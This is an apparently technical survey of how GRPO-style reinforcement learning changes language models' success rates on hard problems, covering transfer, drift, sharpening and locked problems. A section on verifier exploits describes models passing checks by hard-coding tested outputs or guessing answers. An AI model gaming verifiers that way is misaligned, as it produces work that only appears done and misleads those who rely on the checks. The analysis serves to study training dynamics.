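*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of first-order expansion, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step's length. With $B$ prompts in the batch, $G$ rollouts each and no clipping, the update is an average of scores weighted by their advantages, so

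$$\Delta \log p(x) \approx \frac{\eta}{BG} \sum_{x' \neq x} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_{x',i}\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x'),\ \bar s(x) \big\rangle$$

Each inner product measures whether making an answer more likely on another prompt $x'$ also makes correct answers to $x$ more likely. If it does, the update raises $p(x)$ when the answer to $x'$ passed and lowers it when the answer failed, because a failed answer has a negative advantage. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it, so with them the actual parameter change replaces $\eta g$.

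This formula has no factor of $p$, unlike the gradient of a prompt's own expected reward. A given inner product therefore multiplies a success rate of one in a million by the same factor as a rate of one in a hundred.

Raising $p$ from one in a million to one in a hundred multiplies it by 10,000, which adds $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats (the unit of natural logarithms) to $\log p$. Spread evenly over correct answers of 1,000 tokens, this is 0.0092 nats per token, enough to raise a token's probability from 0.900 to 0.908.

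Such tiny changes add up to a large one only if they are in the same direction. If each of the 1,000 tokens went up or down by 0.0092 nats at random, the total change would typically be about $0.0092 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.29$ nats, which multiplies or divides the answer's probability by 1.3 instead of 10,000.

The rise also need not be spread evenly. Suppose a solution depends on five decisive steps, and the model gets each one right 6.3% of the time. It then gets all five right about once in a million attempts. If practice on other problems raises each step to 40%, the whole solution succeeds about once in a hundred attempts. The model can learn the steps separately, without training on a complete solution to the hard problem, by practicing on problems that need only one or two of them and where it often earns a reward.

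At a success rate of 0.01, 160 rollouts have an 80% chance of including a pass. Updates from other prompts can therefore raise a problem's success rate enough for a rollout to pass, and the problem's own rewards can then raise it further. The first passing rollout is still a lucky sample, but the base model would almost certainly not have produced one in 160 attempts.

The inner product also distinguishes two ways other prompts can change a success rate. In *transfer*, the inner product is systematically positive because correct answers to this problem share something, such as a method or a habit of checking, with the answers that training reinforces on other prompts. In *drift*, the inner product has no such relation to solving the problem, so the success rate could as easily fall as rise. Drift also includes changes from the parts of the update that ignore the reward, such as weight decay.

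We cannot determine from the mathematics alone whether to expect transfer or drift. *TraPO* (2025) derives how an update on one question affects the answers to another, but it can determine the sign of that effect only by explicitly assuming that the gradients align. In a single run, transfer and drift can produce the same rising success rate on a given problem. Across runs with different random seeds, transfer should consistently raise that rate, while drift should raise it in some runs and lower it in others.

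### Exploits are a kind of success, not an origin

Step 4 listed a flaw in the verifier among the possible origins of new successes. But a flaw only means that the verifier will accept a certain kind of answer. An exploit, like a correct solution, earns no reward until the model produces it.

The success rate $p$ counts every rollout that passes the verifier, including exploits, so the arithmetic of rare hits applies to them too. If a model solves a problem correctly with probability 0.001 and exploits the verifier with probability 0.004, then $p = 0.005$ and the first hit is an exploit four times out of five. The log-probability formula also still holds, with $\bar s(x)$ as the mean score of all passing answers, correct or not.

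How a success came about is therefore a separate question from whether it is genuine. A success can come from a rare hit, transfer, drift, or outside help. Outside help is information, such as a hint or a worked solution, that does not come from the model's own rollouts and rewards. The list is complete only because drift covers every change in the success rate that is neither transfer nor outside help.

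The second question has three possible answers. A passing rollout may be a correct solution, an exploit, or a *lucky guess*, where the final answer is right but the reasoning does not support it. A lucky guess is strictly a type of exploit, since it passes without doing the task. Treating it separately is useful because other exploits may work on many problems, while a guess passes only when it happens to match the correct answer.

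| | Correct solution | Exploit | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare hit** | The model samples a valid derivation that it finds once in a thousand attempts. | The model happens to write a program that handles only the tested inputs. | A wrong derivation happens to end on the right number. |
| **Transfer** | A method that earned rewards on other problems also solves this one. | A trick that fooled the verifier on other problems works here too. | A habit of guessing small whole numbers, rewarded elsewhere, gives the right answer here. |
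| **Drift** | An unrelated change in wording makes the right first step more likely. | An unrelated change makes the model print a fixed output more often. | The model's favourite wrong number changes and happens to match the answer. |
| **Outside help** | A hint leads the model through a valid solution. | An example program in the training data contains hard-coded outputs. | A hint reveals the answer, and the model adds reasoning that does not lead to it. |

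Knowing how a success arose tells us little about whether the solution is correct. Showing that it came by transfer rules out chance, but the model may have transferred a trick. Conversely, checking by hand that a solution is correct does not tell us whether training taught it or the base model could already produce it occasionally.

GRPO reinforces successes in all three columns, and this can affect what the model learns later. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model that must choose the right subtask at each step of a solution. If the base model chooses correctly often enough, training reinforces the correct chain of steps. If it doesn't, a correct choice at one step may not clearly raise the final reward, and training may then reinforce flawed chains that sometimes reach the right answer. On a very hard problem, the first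 success could be such a chain.

### The claim that GRPO only reweights the base model

Some researchers make a stronger claim than the four-step argument. On their view, GRPO can never find solutions that are new to the model, because it only changes the weights of answers that the base model can already produce. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give a proof. They consider the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. With 0/1 rewards, this policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model passes with probability $p$, the optimal policy passes with probability $p^*$, where

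$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p = 0$, then $p^* = 0$, so no amount of training helps. If $p$ is tiny, the gain is at most a fixed multiple of it, $(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,p$. Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO sharpens what pretraining provided and cannot discover solutions whose initial probability is negligible.

The proof is correct, but its relevance to real training depends on its assumptions. As the previous section explained, the case $p = 0$ hardly ever arises. The set of answers with nonzero probability, called the *support*, includes practically every answer, even proofs that nobody has found yet, so the claim that training stays within the support rules out almost nothing.

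The bound for small $p$ depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises a success rate of one in a million to only 2.7 in a million. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 72 billion, and the optimal policy passes the same problem more than 99.99% of the time. Its success rate on that problem stays below one half only if $\beta$ is above about 0.07. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact figures. Many runs use a smaller $\beta$ or set it to zero. Replacing the reference model during training, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, loosens the limit further, because the factor applies again after each replacement.

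So at typical settings, the optimal policy would solve even extremely hard problems. Sampling prevents GRPO from reaching it, because the optimal policy depends on the reward of every possible answer, and GRPO learns the reward only of answers it samples.

The theory also treats each prompt as if it had its own parameters. No success rate could then fall, because the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is always greater than 1, but real training lowers many of them. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model trained with a variant of GRPO, with its base model, using at least 1,024 samples per question. The trained model solved 48 questions on which the base model had no success, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Sampling noise alone would have made these two counts roughly equal.

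Two problems with the same base success rate can have very different rates after training, although by the formula they should have the same one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports a base model that passed 14 of 128 attempts on each of two AIME problems. After training, one ProRL model passed 105 of 128 on the first problem and none on the second. This difference was not sampling noise, since splitting the 128 attempts on the first problem into two halves gave 53 and 52 passes out of 64.

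Yang explains the difference with a modified form of reweighting, in which training also raises the probability of answers that were already likely. If most of the base model's failures on a problem give the same wrong answer, training can amplify that answer. If the failures are scattered, no single wrong answer competes strongly with the correct one. The success rate alone does not distinguish these cases. The result therefore counts against the simple formula, but not against every theory in which training only reweights existing answers.

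The simple theory does describe what happens when the KL penalty is strong enough. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, when each accepted wrong answer counted on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the wrong answers' share of the accepted probability by about 10 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.3$, the share stayed at its base-model level, as the theory predicts. Accuracy fell from 98% to 82% because the penalty also preserved the base model's mistakes.

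The practical version of the claim, that GRPO makes little progress where the base model almost never succeeds, holds up better. Ni and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on string puzzles so that they could control exactly what the models had seen before GRPO. GRPO improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, such as ones with more steps, only when pretraining had included enough similar examples. This result fits the reweighting theory and the sampling explanation equally well, because a model with almost no relevant pretraining gets mostly all-fail groups on such puzzles and would learn little from them even if nothing else limited GRPO.

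Whether the base model "can already produce" a solution also depends on how many samples one draws. In tests by Wu and colleagues on graph-colouring puzzles with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% at the first attempt. The base model solved none at the first attempt, 29% within 256 attempts and 90% within 4,096. Solving most of these puzzles therefore looks like a new ability if the base model gets 256 attempts, but like an old one that training made far more reliable if it gets 4,096.

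## Transfer: learning carried over from other prompts

The clearest way to demonstrate transfer between prompts is to find problems that a model never solves, train it only on other problems, and retest it on the unsolved ones. An experiment that did this with a path-finding puzzle showed a large effect. The evidence from mathematics is weaker, and training on other problems seems to give almost no improvement on some hard ones.

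### A path-finding task that the base model never solves

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a language model to find paths in star graphs, which have a centre node with several separate branches. The prompt lists the graph's connections as pairs of numbers and names the centre and the node at the end of one branch. The model must write out the path between them, such as 4, 2, 7. The verifier compares this with the one correct path, so it is hard to exploit.

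The hard version has 10 branches of 10 nodes each, counting the shared centre node, so the prompt lists 90 connections. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never solved it. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would succeed one time in ten, so this model must also have had trouble following a branch to its end.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on the hard graphs, and the success rate stayed at zero with all of them:

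- Dr. GRPO, with groups of 5, had only all-fail groups and so no reward gradient.
- VinePPO scores each step of an answer by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by sampling three continuations before the step and three after it. The continuations all failed too, so every step scored zero.
- Progress rewards work similarly, but a second model writes the continuations. When this second model could already solve many of the hard graphs, about half of the steps or more got a nonzero score. The model in training still learned nothing useful, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.
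- Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right. Its formula also lowers the probability of failed answers, with a weight that becomes large when nearly all fail. This again led to repeated characters, and a stronger KL penalty stabilized training without producing any successes.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of length 3, where the base model started at about 20%. The failures on the hard graphs therefore probably do not come from faulty implementations.

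Prakash and Buvanesh then kept Dr. GRPO as it was and changed the training data. When they mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of 5-by-5 graphs (five branches of length 5), the model learned to solve both and reached about 85% on the hard ones.

In the most telling result, **a model trained only on 5-by-5 graphs solved about 65% of the 10-by-10 graphs, although it had never received a reward on one.** Reinforcing a rare success cannot explain this, because the model had no training rollouts on the 10-by-10 graphs. Drift is also a poor explanation, since changes unrelated to path-finding would be very unlikely to produce correct ten-node paths about two-thirds of the time. Guessing the branch gives at most 10%, so the model must have learned to search.

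In the mixed run, the model also received rewards on the hard graphs once it began to solve them, which may explain some of the difference between 65% and 85%.

### The easier task has to use the same procedure

Not every easy graph helped. Except in the run on 5-by-5 graphs alone, each size made up an equal share of the training data.

| Training graphs (branches by length) | Result on 10-by-10 graphs |
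|---|---|
| 10-by-10 only | No successes |
| 10-by-10 and 5-by-2 | No help |
| 10-by-10 and 2-by-5 | No help |
| 10-by-10 and 5-by-5 | About 85% |
| 5-by-5 only | About 65% |
| All four sizes | Solved, with training reward reaching 1.0 |

In a 5-by-2 graph, the target is directly connected to the centre, so the model can find the answer by looking up a single pair. It learned this lookup but showed no sign of backtracking on the harder graphs. With 2-by-5 graphs in the mixture instead, it learned to follow branches but often tried only two before answering. In both mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and failed the hard half.

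To solve a 5-by-5 graph, the model must follow a branch to its end, go back if it is the wrong one, and try the next until it finds the target. The 10-by-10 graph requires the same steps, repeated more times.

Some arithmetic shows why a model can get rewards on the smaller graph but not on the larger one. Suppose the model checks every branch and handles each connection correctly 90% of the time. A 5-by-5 graph has 20 connections, so the model succeeds with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. With 90 connections, the probability is $0.9^{90} \approx 0.008\%$, or about 1 in 13,000. If practice on the small graphs raises the reliability per connection to 99.5%, the success rates rise to 90% and 64%. The per-connection rates are invented, but they show how a moderate gain on a short task can let the model usually solve a long task that was practically impossible before.

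The mixture of all four sizes includes the 5-by-5 graphs, which already worked without the 5-by-2 and 2-by-5 graphs. The result therefore shows that adding the unhelpful graphs did no harm, but it doesn't show that variety is enough. Prakash and Buvanesh do not report a mixture with the 5-by-2 and 2-by-5 graphs but without the 5-by-5 ones, which would test whether the model can learn the two halves of the procedure separately. They recommend including every available difficulty, since it is hard to tell in advance which problems will help.

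The size of the step from easy to hard also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very simple transformer that can already carry out individual operations and only has to learn to chain them in the right order. Beyond a certain chain length, the initial gradient is exponentially small. But if the training data mixes lengths, learning the short problems makes slightly longer ones learnable, and those in turn help with even longer ones.

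Progress is steady when each length is only a small multiple of the one before, but large gaps lead to long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the data had only a few widely spaced lengths, the models made no progress on the harder ones for long periods, and on some they never made any. A model can therefore fail on a prompt for most of a run and then improve abruptly through ordinary transfer, so a late jump in reward is not in itself a sign of an exploit.

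*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves a related result for a method that divides long problems into short blocks and trains on those first. The amount of initial training this method needs depends on how often the base model solves a block. When GRPO is applied directly to the full problems, the amount of training needed depends on how often the base model solves a whole problem, which can be exponentially rarer.

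### Learning skills separately and combining them

The earlier example of a solution with five decisive steps assumed that a model can learn each step separately and then combine them. Experiments on composing skills suggest that models often fail to combine what they have learned.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step problem asks for several insertions and deletions in a row, and only the final array is graded. He, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on single-step problems and another on multi-step problems, using GRPO with 0/1 rewards and the same number of training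 steps for both.

Training on single steps often improved performance on those steps but did little for sequences. Models trained on sequences got substantially better at them, and generally did as well or better on single steps too. The pattern held across three model families and was strongest on a task where the model computes several branches and then merges the results. All the models could do the individual steps of that task almost perfectly, but the one trained on single steps fell to near-zero accuracy on the full task as the problems grew.

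This fits the star-graph results. A 5-by-5 graph is a small version of the whole task, while a 5-by-2 graph involves only one part of it. In a sequence, the model must also carry intermediate results forward and switch between operations, neither of which it practices on single-step problems.

Reinforcement learning also taught composition in other experiments when the training problems required it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on worked solutions that chained three functions, then trained some of them further with reinforcement learning on chains of the same length. Compared with training on worked solutions alone, adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 43.7% on single functions and by an average of 40.3% on unseen chains of two to eight functions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on combined tasks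 works well if supervised fine-tuning teaches the individual skills first. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached 36.9% on the paper's zero-shot test.

These accuracy figures leave open whether the model could already solve the new combinations before training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new combinations of familiar instructions. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the model's first answer, and the two methods did about equally well when the model had many attempts. In that case at least, much of the benefit came from raising the probability of correct combinations that sampling could already find.

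Transfer also depends on what the model can do at the start. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models on one of three types of probability question about cause and effect, and tested them on the other types. Reinforcement learning carried over better than supervised fine-tuning for models with 7 billion parameters or more, but not for a 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, the small model tried to work through the calculation step by step but rarely succeeded, and after training it gave an answer without attempting the calculation. A fifth of the reward was for correct formatting, so a well-formatted wrong answer still received part of the reward.

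### Transfer between subjects and formats

Training on one type of problem can improve accuracy on very different types. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced *Reasoning Gym*, a collection of more than 100 programs that generate and check reasoning problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on one category at a time and tested it on others. After training on algorithmic tasks, its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry and from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra.

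Better formatting could explain some of this, because the model also earned a small reward for using the correct answer format, and a verifier may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. But a copy of the model trained on games, with the same format reward, reached only 6.8% on geometry. Unless that copy learned the format much less well, most of the gain from algorithmic training must come from something else.

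Accuracy on a set of visual pattern puzzles in text form fell from 6.5% to 4.2% after training on algebra. A more widely quoted result is that training on games raised accuracy on an unseen game from 0% to 3.3%. This is weak evidence because the test had 50 problems, so the gain is fewer than two problems on average.

However, a model may fail to carry a procedure over to the same problem in a different format. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding the shortest time to finish a job when some steps can run in parallel. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as Python code. The same algorithm solves all three versions, yet models trained on graphs or code did not reliably get better at the ordinary-language version.

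Even so, the graph training was useful preparation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% on the ordinary-language test after 40 steps on graphs followed by 40 on ordinary language, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone. Training on other prompts can therefore help a model learn from the rewards on a given prompt, even if that training alone produces few successes there. The benefit may never appear if no rollout on that prompt earns a reward.

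### New successes on problems outside the training set

Problems outside the training set are a clean test of transfer because they never contribute a gradient. Unless training includes outside help, any change in their success rates must come from transfer or drift.

The 265 base-unsolved problems that Chen and colleagues followed in their study of overtraining meet these conditions. They come from the benchmarks AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, while the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on a separate set of about 7,500 math problems.

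| Correct answers among 256 samples | Problems at epoch 2 | Problems at epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 |

Early in training, about a quarter of the unsolved problems had at least one correct answer, but by the end only 14% did. Over six checkpoints, 134 of the 265 problems had a correct answer at least once, but only 11 had five or more at the same checkpoint.

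The problem with the strongest evidence against chance had at least ten correct answers at epoch 20. If its success rate had not changed, the probability that all of those answers would fall in the later set would be less than 1 in 1,000, according to the exact test for chance entries.

Losses were four times as common as gains. Of 711 problems that the base model had solved at least once, 152 had no correct answer at epoch 20. Sampling noise alone would have produced roughly equal numbers of losses and gains. In 32 of the losses, the base model had given at least five correct answers, so bad luck is unlikely to explain most of these. Training on other problems clearly changed success rates on these benchmarks, and for problems near the limit of what the model could solve, it lowered more rates than it raised.

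The scoring makes the gains harder to interpret. In the tracking, the base model left 193 OlympiadBench problems unsolved, but the paper's main results imply only about 145. The main results accept a correct answer in any box in the response. The tracking probably used a stricter rule, so some gains may come from the model putting its answers in the right place.

The other is the training method, which appears to have been a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 and a running-average baseline. Unlike GRPO, this method gets a gradient from all-fail groups. The reasoning behind a held-out test still holds, but GRPO might have produced different numbers of gains and losses.

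The tracking gives modest evidence of transfer to unsolved mathematics problems. Repeated correct answers on a few of them are hard to attribute to luck, but there was no jump like the one from zero to 65% on the star graphs.

### Training only on hard problems

The choice of training problems may affect how much transfers to unsolved ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on only the hard or only the easy problems in the MATH training set, and compared both with training on all of it. After 512 steps, pass@128 on three benchmarks was:

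| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The hard-only model did better than the other two trained models on every benchmark, though it barely improved on the base model. Nguyen and colleagues also found that, on benchmark problems the base model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily during hard-only training but not during training on the full set.

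When problems are chosen because the base model scored zero on them, their scores can only stay at zero or rise, so sampling noise alone would produce some rise. But noise would affect both trained models, and it would not make the rise grow with the number of training steps. The comparison therefore supports real gains on unsolved problems, which were again outside the training set.

When Nguyen and colleagues extended hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, mainly because the model could no longer solve some problems it had been able to solve before. This may explain why average scores often show no new abilities, since losses on easier problems can outweigh gains on harder ones.

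To choose the hard problems for this experiment, Nguyen and colleagues first trained a model on the full set, discarded every problem that it still never solved, and ranked the rest by its accuracy. They therefore selected problems on which reinforcement learning was already known to produce some success. They also ran each configuration only once. With a Llama model of similar size, training only on hard problems again did better than training on everything, but pass@128 on OlympiadBench was 57.8%, below the base model's 61.0%.

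Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's level. Their method gives every failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean, so it makes the sampled wrong answers less likely.

Hard problems are not necessarily the best training data in general. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that a mixture of easy and medium problems gave the best results, ahead of the full dataset. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, training only on hard problems made the model more likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts, but did little for average accuracy, even on the training problems themselves.

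### Hard problems that other problems do not help

Models fail to learn some hard problems even when they sometimes solve them. Chen, He and Zhao focused on hard problems, defined as those with a success rate below 10%, that earned rewards during training. They call such a problem unlearnable if its success rate is still below 10% once validation performance has stopped improving. For the three models they tested, between 17% and 30% of all hard problems were unlearnable, about as many as the model learned.

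A shortage of successful rollouts does not seem to be why the unlearnable problems fail to improve. Chen, He and Zhao sampled 32 rollouts per problem and reused earlier successes where necessary, so that each group of eight contained exactly one success, but these problems still did not improve. Training on them alone with 64 rollouts per group, or directly on a larger model's correct answers, did not help meaningfully either. Loosening the clip and removing the KL penalty also made no difference.

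Chen, He and Zhao then compared gradients between problems. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 answers from the initial model, kept the correct ones, and averaged the gradients from training on them. They measured the similarity of two problems' gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gradients of easy problems had similarities above 0.7 with one another. The gradients of unlearnable problems were much less similar to each other and to those of the rest of the training data.

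Low similarity means that training on other problems does little to make these correct answers more likely, according to the formula for how an update on one prompt changes log-probability on another. The formula holds only for small changes, but Nguyen and colleagues found that a first-order approximation around the base model describes models after reinforcement learning quite accurately. Chen, He and Zhao also measured the gradients again after 50 training steps and found that the unlearnable problems still had low similarity.

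Problems that look alike to a person may have quite different gradients. In one unlearnable problem, the task is to find the positive integer $x$ with $x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3)+1 = 379^2$. Chen, He and Zhao had GPT-5 write variants of the unlearnable problems. The variants of this one differed from it in little more than the numbers and variable names, but the gradient similarity was only 0.30. Training on such variants helped little with the original problems. GPT-5 also broke each problem into subproblems, which the model learned easily, but this too helped little with the originals. He et al. likewise found, with data structures, that learning the parts did not teach the model to combine them.

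Training on the other problems first and adding the unlearnable ones later did not help either. Reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply after long enough training, but validation performance fell at the same time. This suggests that the model was memorizing those problems at the expense of its general ability.

Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the base model represents these problems badly, in a way that reinforcement learning can hardly repair. But the low similarity could also come from lucky guesses. On unlearnable problems, answers with the right final result often contained incoherent or false reasoning. If many of them were guesses, their gradients would make bad reasoning more likely, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the gradients of sound solutions to other problems. A valid solution to the same problem might have a more typical gradient. Training on a larger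 model's answers failed, which counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because the researchers selected those answers by their final result too.

These experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters and excluded problems that never earned a reward, so we cannot estimate from them how many all-fail problems would also resist transfer. Earlier training may affect transfer. Chen, He and Zhao found higher gradient similarity on hard problems in two versions of a Llama model that had been trained on 20 billion additional tokens before any reinforcement learning. They did not test whether those versions could learn the problems that the original model could not.

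## Drift: success rates that move without learning about the problem

*Drift* is a change in success rate from updates in which the model learned nothing specific to solving the problem. It is hardest to tell apart from transfer when training improves how the model delivers its answers.

### Finishing and boxing an answer

Verifiers for mathematics usually look for the final answer in a box, which the prompt tells the model to write. A rollout fails if it has no box or reaches the token limit before giving an answer. A model may therefore have a success rate near zero on a problem whose mathematics it can do. If training on other problems teaches it to box its answers and finish within the token limit, its success rate on this problem can jump.

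In an extreme case, Yang found that the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it still left 77% unfinished, and its accuracy stayed at 4.3%. A version trained with reinforcement learning left only 2% unfinished, and its accuracy was 26 percentage points higher. Learning to stop probably accounts for part of that gain, but the unfinished answers may also have contained mathematical errors.

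The model has picked up a useful habit, and this counts as learning if the task includes finishing within the limit, as it does for someone who needs an answer. But the gain isn't evidence that the model learned to solve the problem, so it counts as drift if the claim is about problem-solving.

One way to check is to grade the base model more leniently, by accepting answers without a box and counting any result it reached before the length limit. If the base model then does as well as the trained one, it could already do the mathematics. If the trained model finishes sooner because it found a shorter derivation, the base model will still do worse under lenient grading, and the trained model did learn something about the problem.

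Repeating the training run with new random seeds does not show whether the gain came from learning about the problem, because the model would learn to box its answers in nearly every run and the gain would recur.

### Penalties, bonuses and noise

The KL penalty, one of the parts of the update that ignore correctness, seems to matter little at common settings. Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO at KL weights of 0.001 and 0.0001, and the relation between success rates before and after training was nearly the same at both weights.

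*ETR* (2026) tested entropy as the only reward and reports that rewarding high entropy produced answers of maximal length and almost no correct ones, while rewarding low entropy shortened the reasoning without improving accuracy. A normal entropy bonus is only a small part of the objective, so its effects should be much milder. But it may not keep a model's answers varied. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models chose their tokens more randomly on average than the base model, yet gave fewer different final answers.

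Updates on unrelated prompts add noise to a model's success rate. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on prompts made of random tokens, with rewards assigned by chance. The model's accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems started at 20.5% and stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Part of that movement may be sampling error in the test.

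### Sharpening towards the likeliest answer

*Sharpening* has larger effects. Training makes answers that were already likely more likely, whether or not they are right. In Yang's GRPO runs, the average number of different final answers among 256 attempts at a problem fell from 18.2 to about 4, and the most common answer's share rose from 51% to about 84%.

Sharpening can explain why problems with the same base success rate end up with very different success rates after training. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one 105 times and the other 0 times. Yang ruled out sampling noise as the cause of this difference by comparing two halves of the trained model's attempts.

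Yang applied the same idea to the whole benchmark of 1,060 competition problems. For each problem, Yang used each half of the samples separately to measure how far the trained model's success rate was above or below the average for problems with a similar base rate. Sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so the two deviations would be uncorrelated if noise were their only cause. For ProRL, their correlation was 0.89.

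The base rates are uncertain, because 14 successes in 128 attempts fit any true rate from roughly 6% to 18%. If the final rate depended only on the base rate, a steep enough curve relating the two rates could turn a small difference between the two problems' true base rates into different outcomes. Yang calculated that the curve would need a slope of at least 5.9 somewhere, more than twice the steepest slope of the curve that best fits the data.

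Split halves cannot rule out luck in training, because both halves come from the same trained model. Four GRPO runs with different group sizes and KL weights offer some evidence about the role of luck. On 7 problems that the base model sometimes solved, all four runs ended with no success in 256 attempts. The answer to one of these problems is a guaranteed bound on a probability, which requires Chebyshev's inequality. The base model usually gave an answer based on the normal distribution instead, and all four trained models gave that wrong answer more than 80% of the time. Yang chose these problems because all four runs had failed on them, so they show that the same loss can recur, but not how often.

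Yang's explanation extends the earlier formula for the optimal policy. If $p$ is the success rate before training and $q$ the rate after it, then

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p} + h + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The term $1/\beta$ is the reward's contribution and is the same for every problem. The formula raises every answer's probability to the power $1/\tau$, which sets the amount of sharpening. The term $h$ depends on how concentrated the correct and incorrect answers are. It is strongly negative when a single wrong answer accounts for most failures.

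When $1/\tau = 2$, sharpening squares each final answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two problems both have a base rate of 10.9%. On the first, the failures are spread over 89 wrong answers with a probability of about 1% each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 60% and 29 others have about 1% each. Sharpening alone, without the push from the reward, raises the success rate to 57% on the first problem and cuts it to 3% on the second.

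Sharpening usually lowers the success rate on base-unsolved problems, because the correct answer is rarely the model's most likely one. The exception is a long problem where the model usually gets each step right but makes occasional mistakes. In the earlier star-graph calculation, a model that got each of 90 connections right 90% of the time succeeded about once in 13,000 attempts. If each step has one wrong alternative, squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the success rate to 98.8% per step and 33% overall.

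The model then goes from almost never solving the problem to solving it a third of the time, without any new information about graphs. Sampling from the base model at half the temperature also squares the token probabilities and would produce the same gain. Testing the base model at low temperature can therefore show how much of an improvement comes from sharpening.

### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

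Yang calls a problem *locked* if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. On the 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem, ProRL and DeepScaleR-1.5B, another model trained from the same base, each had 33 locked problems (3.1%). These problems account for the trained models' deficit at large $k$. The trained models' pass@128 was about 2 percentage points below the base model's on all problems, but about 1 point above it when the locked ones were excluded.

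Some problems are probably locked because of bad luck. A problem whose success rate stays at 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of failing all of another 128 attempts, and the base model had solved 27 of the problems exactly once. But luck does not explain the problems that stay locked over many more attempts. In a separate test, ProRL had 22 locked problems, and 13 of them still had no success after Yang increased the number of attempts to 4,352 per problem.

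On a typical locked problem, the trained models' most common wrong answer made up just over half of all attempts, compared with about a third on similar problems that did not lock. In about half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. Nearly all of these failures were wrong answers rather than formatting or grading errors. More than 99% of DeepScaleR's answers to its locked problems ended normally with a boxed result, and lenient regrading found no correct answers that the verifier had missed.

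One locked problem is to find the volume left in a cube after a region around each corner is removed. The eight regions overlap slightly along the edges, and ignoring the overlap gives 89/125 instead of the correct 179/250. The base model found the right answer once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of its 128 attempts, including some where it wrote down the overlap and then dismissed it.

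Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution by the base model on nine locked problems. ProRL never succeeded when given the first 128 tokens. When given 4,096 tokens, which was most of the solution in many cases, it succeeded in 17% of attempts, but 32 of the 44 successes were on a single problem.

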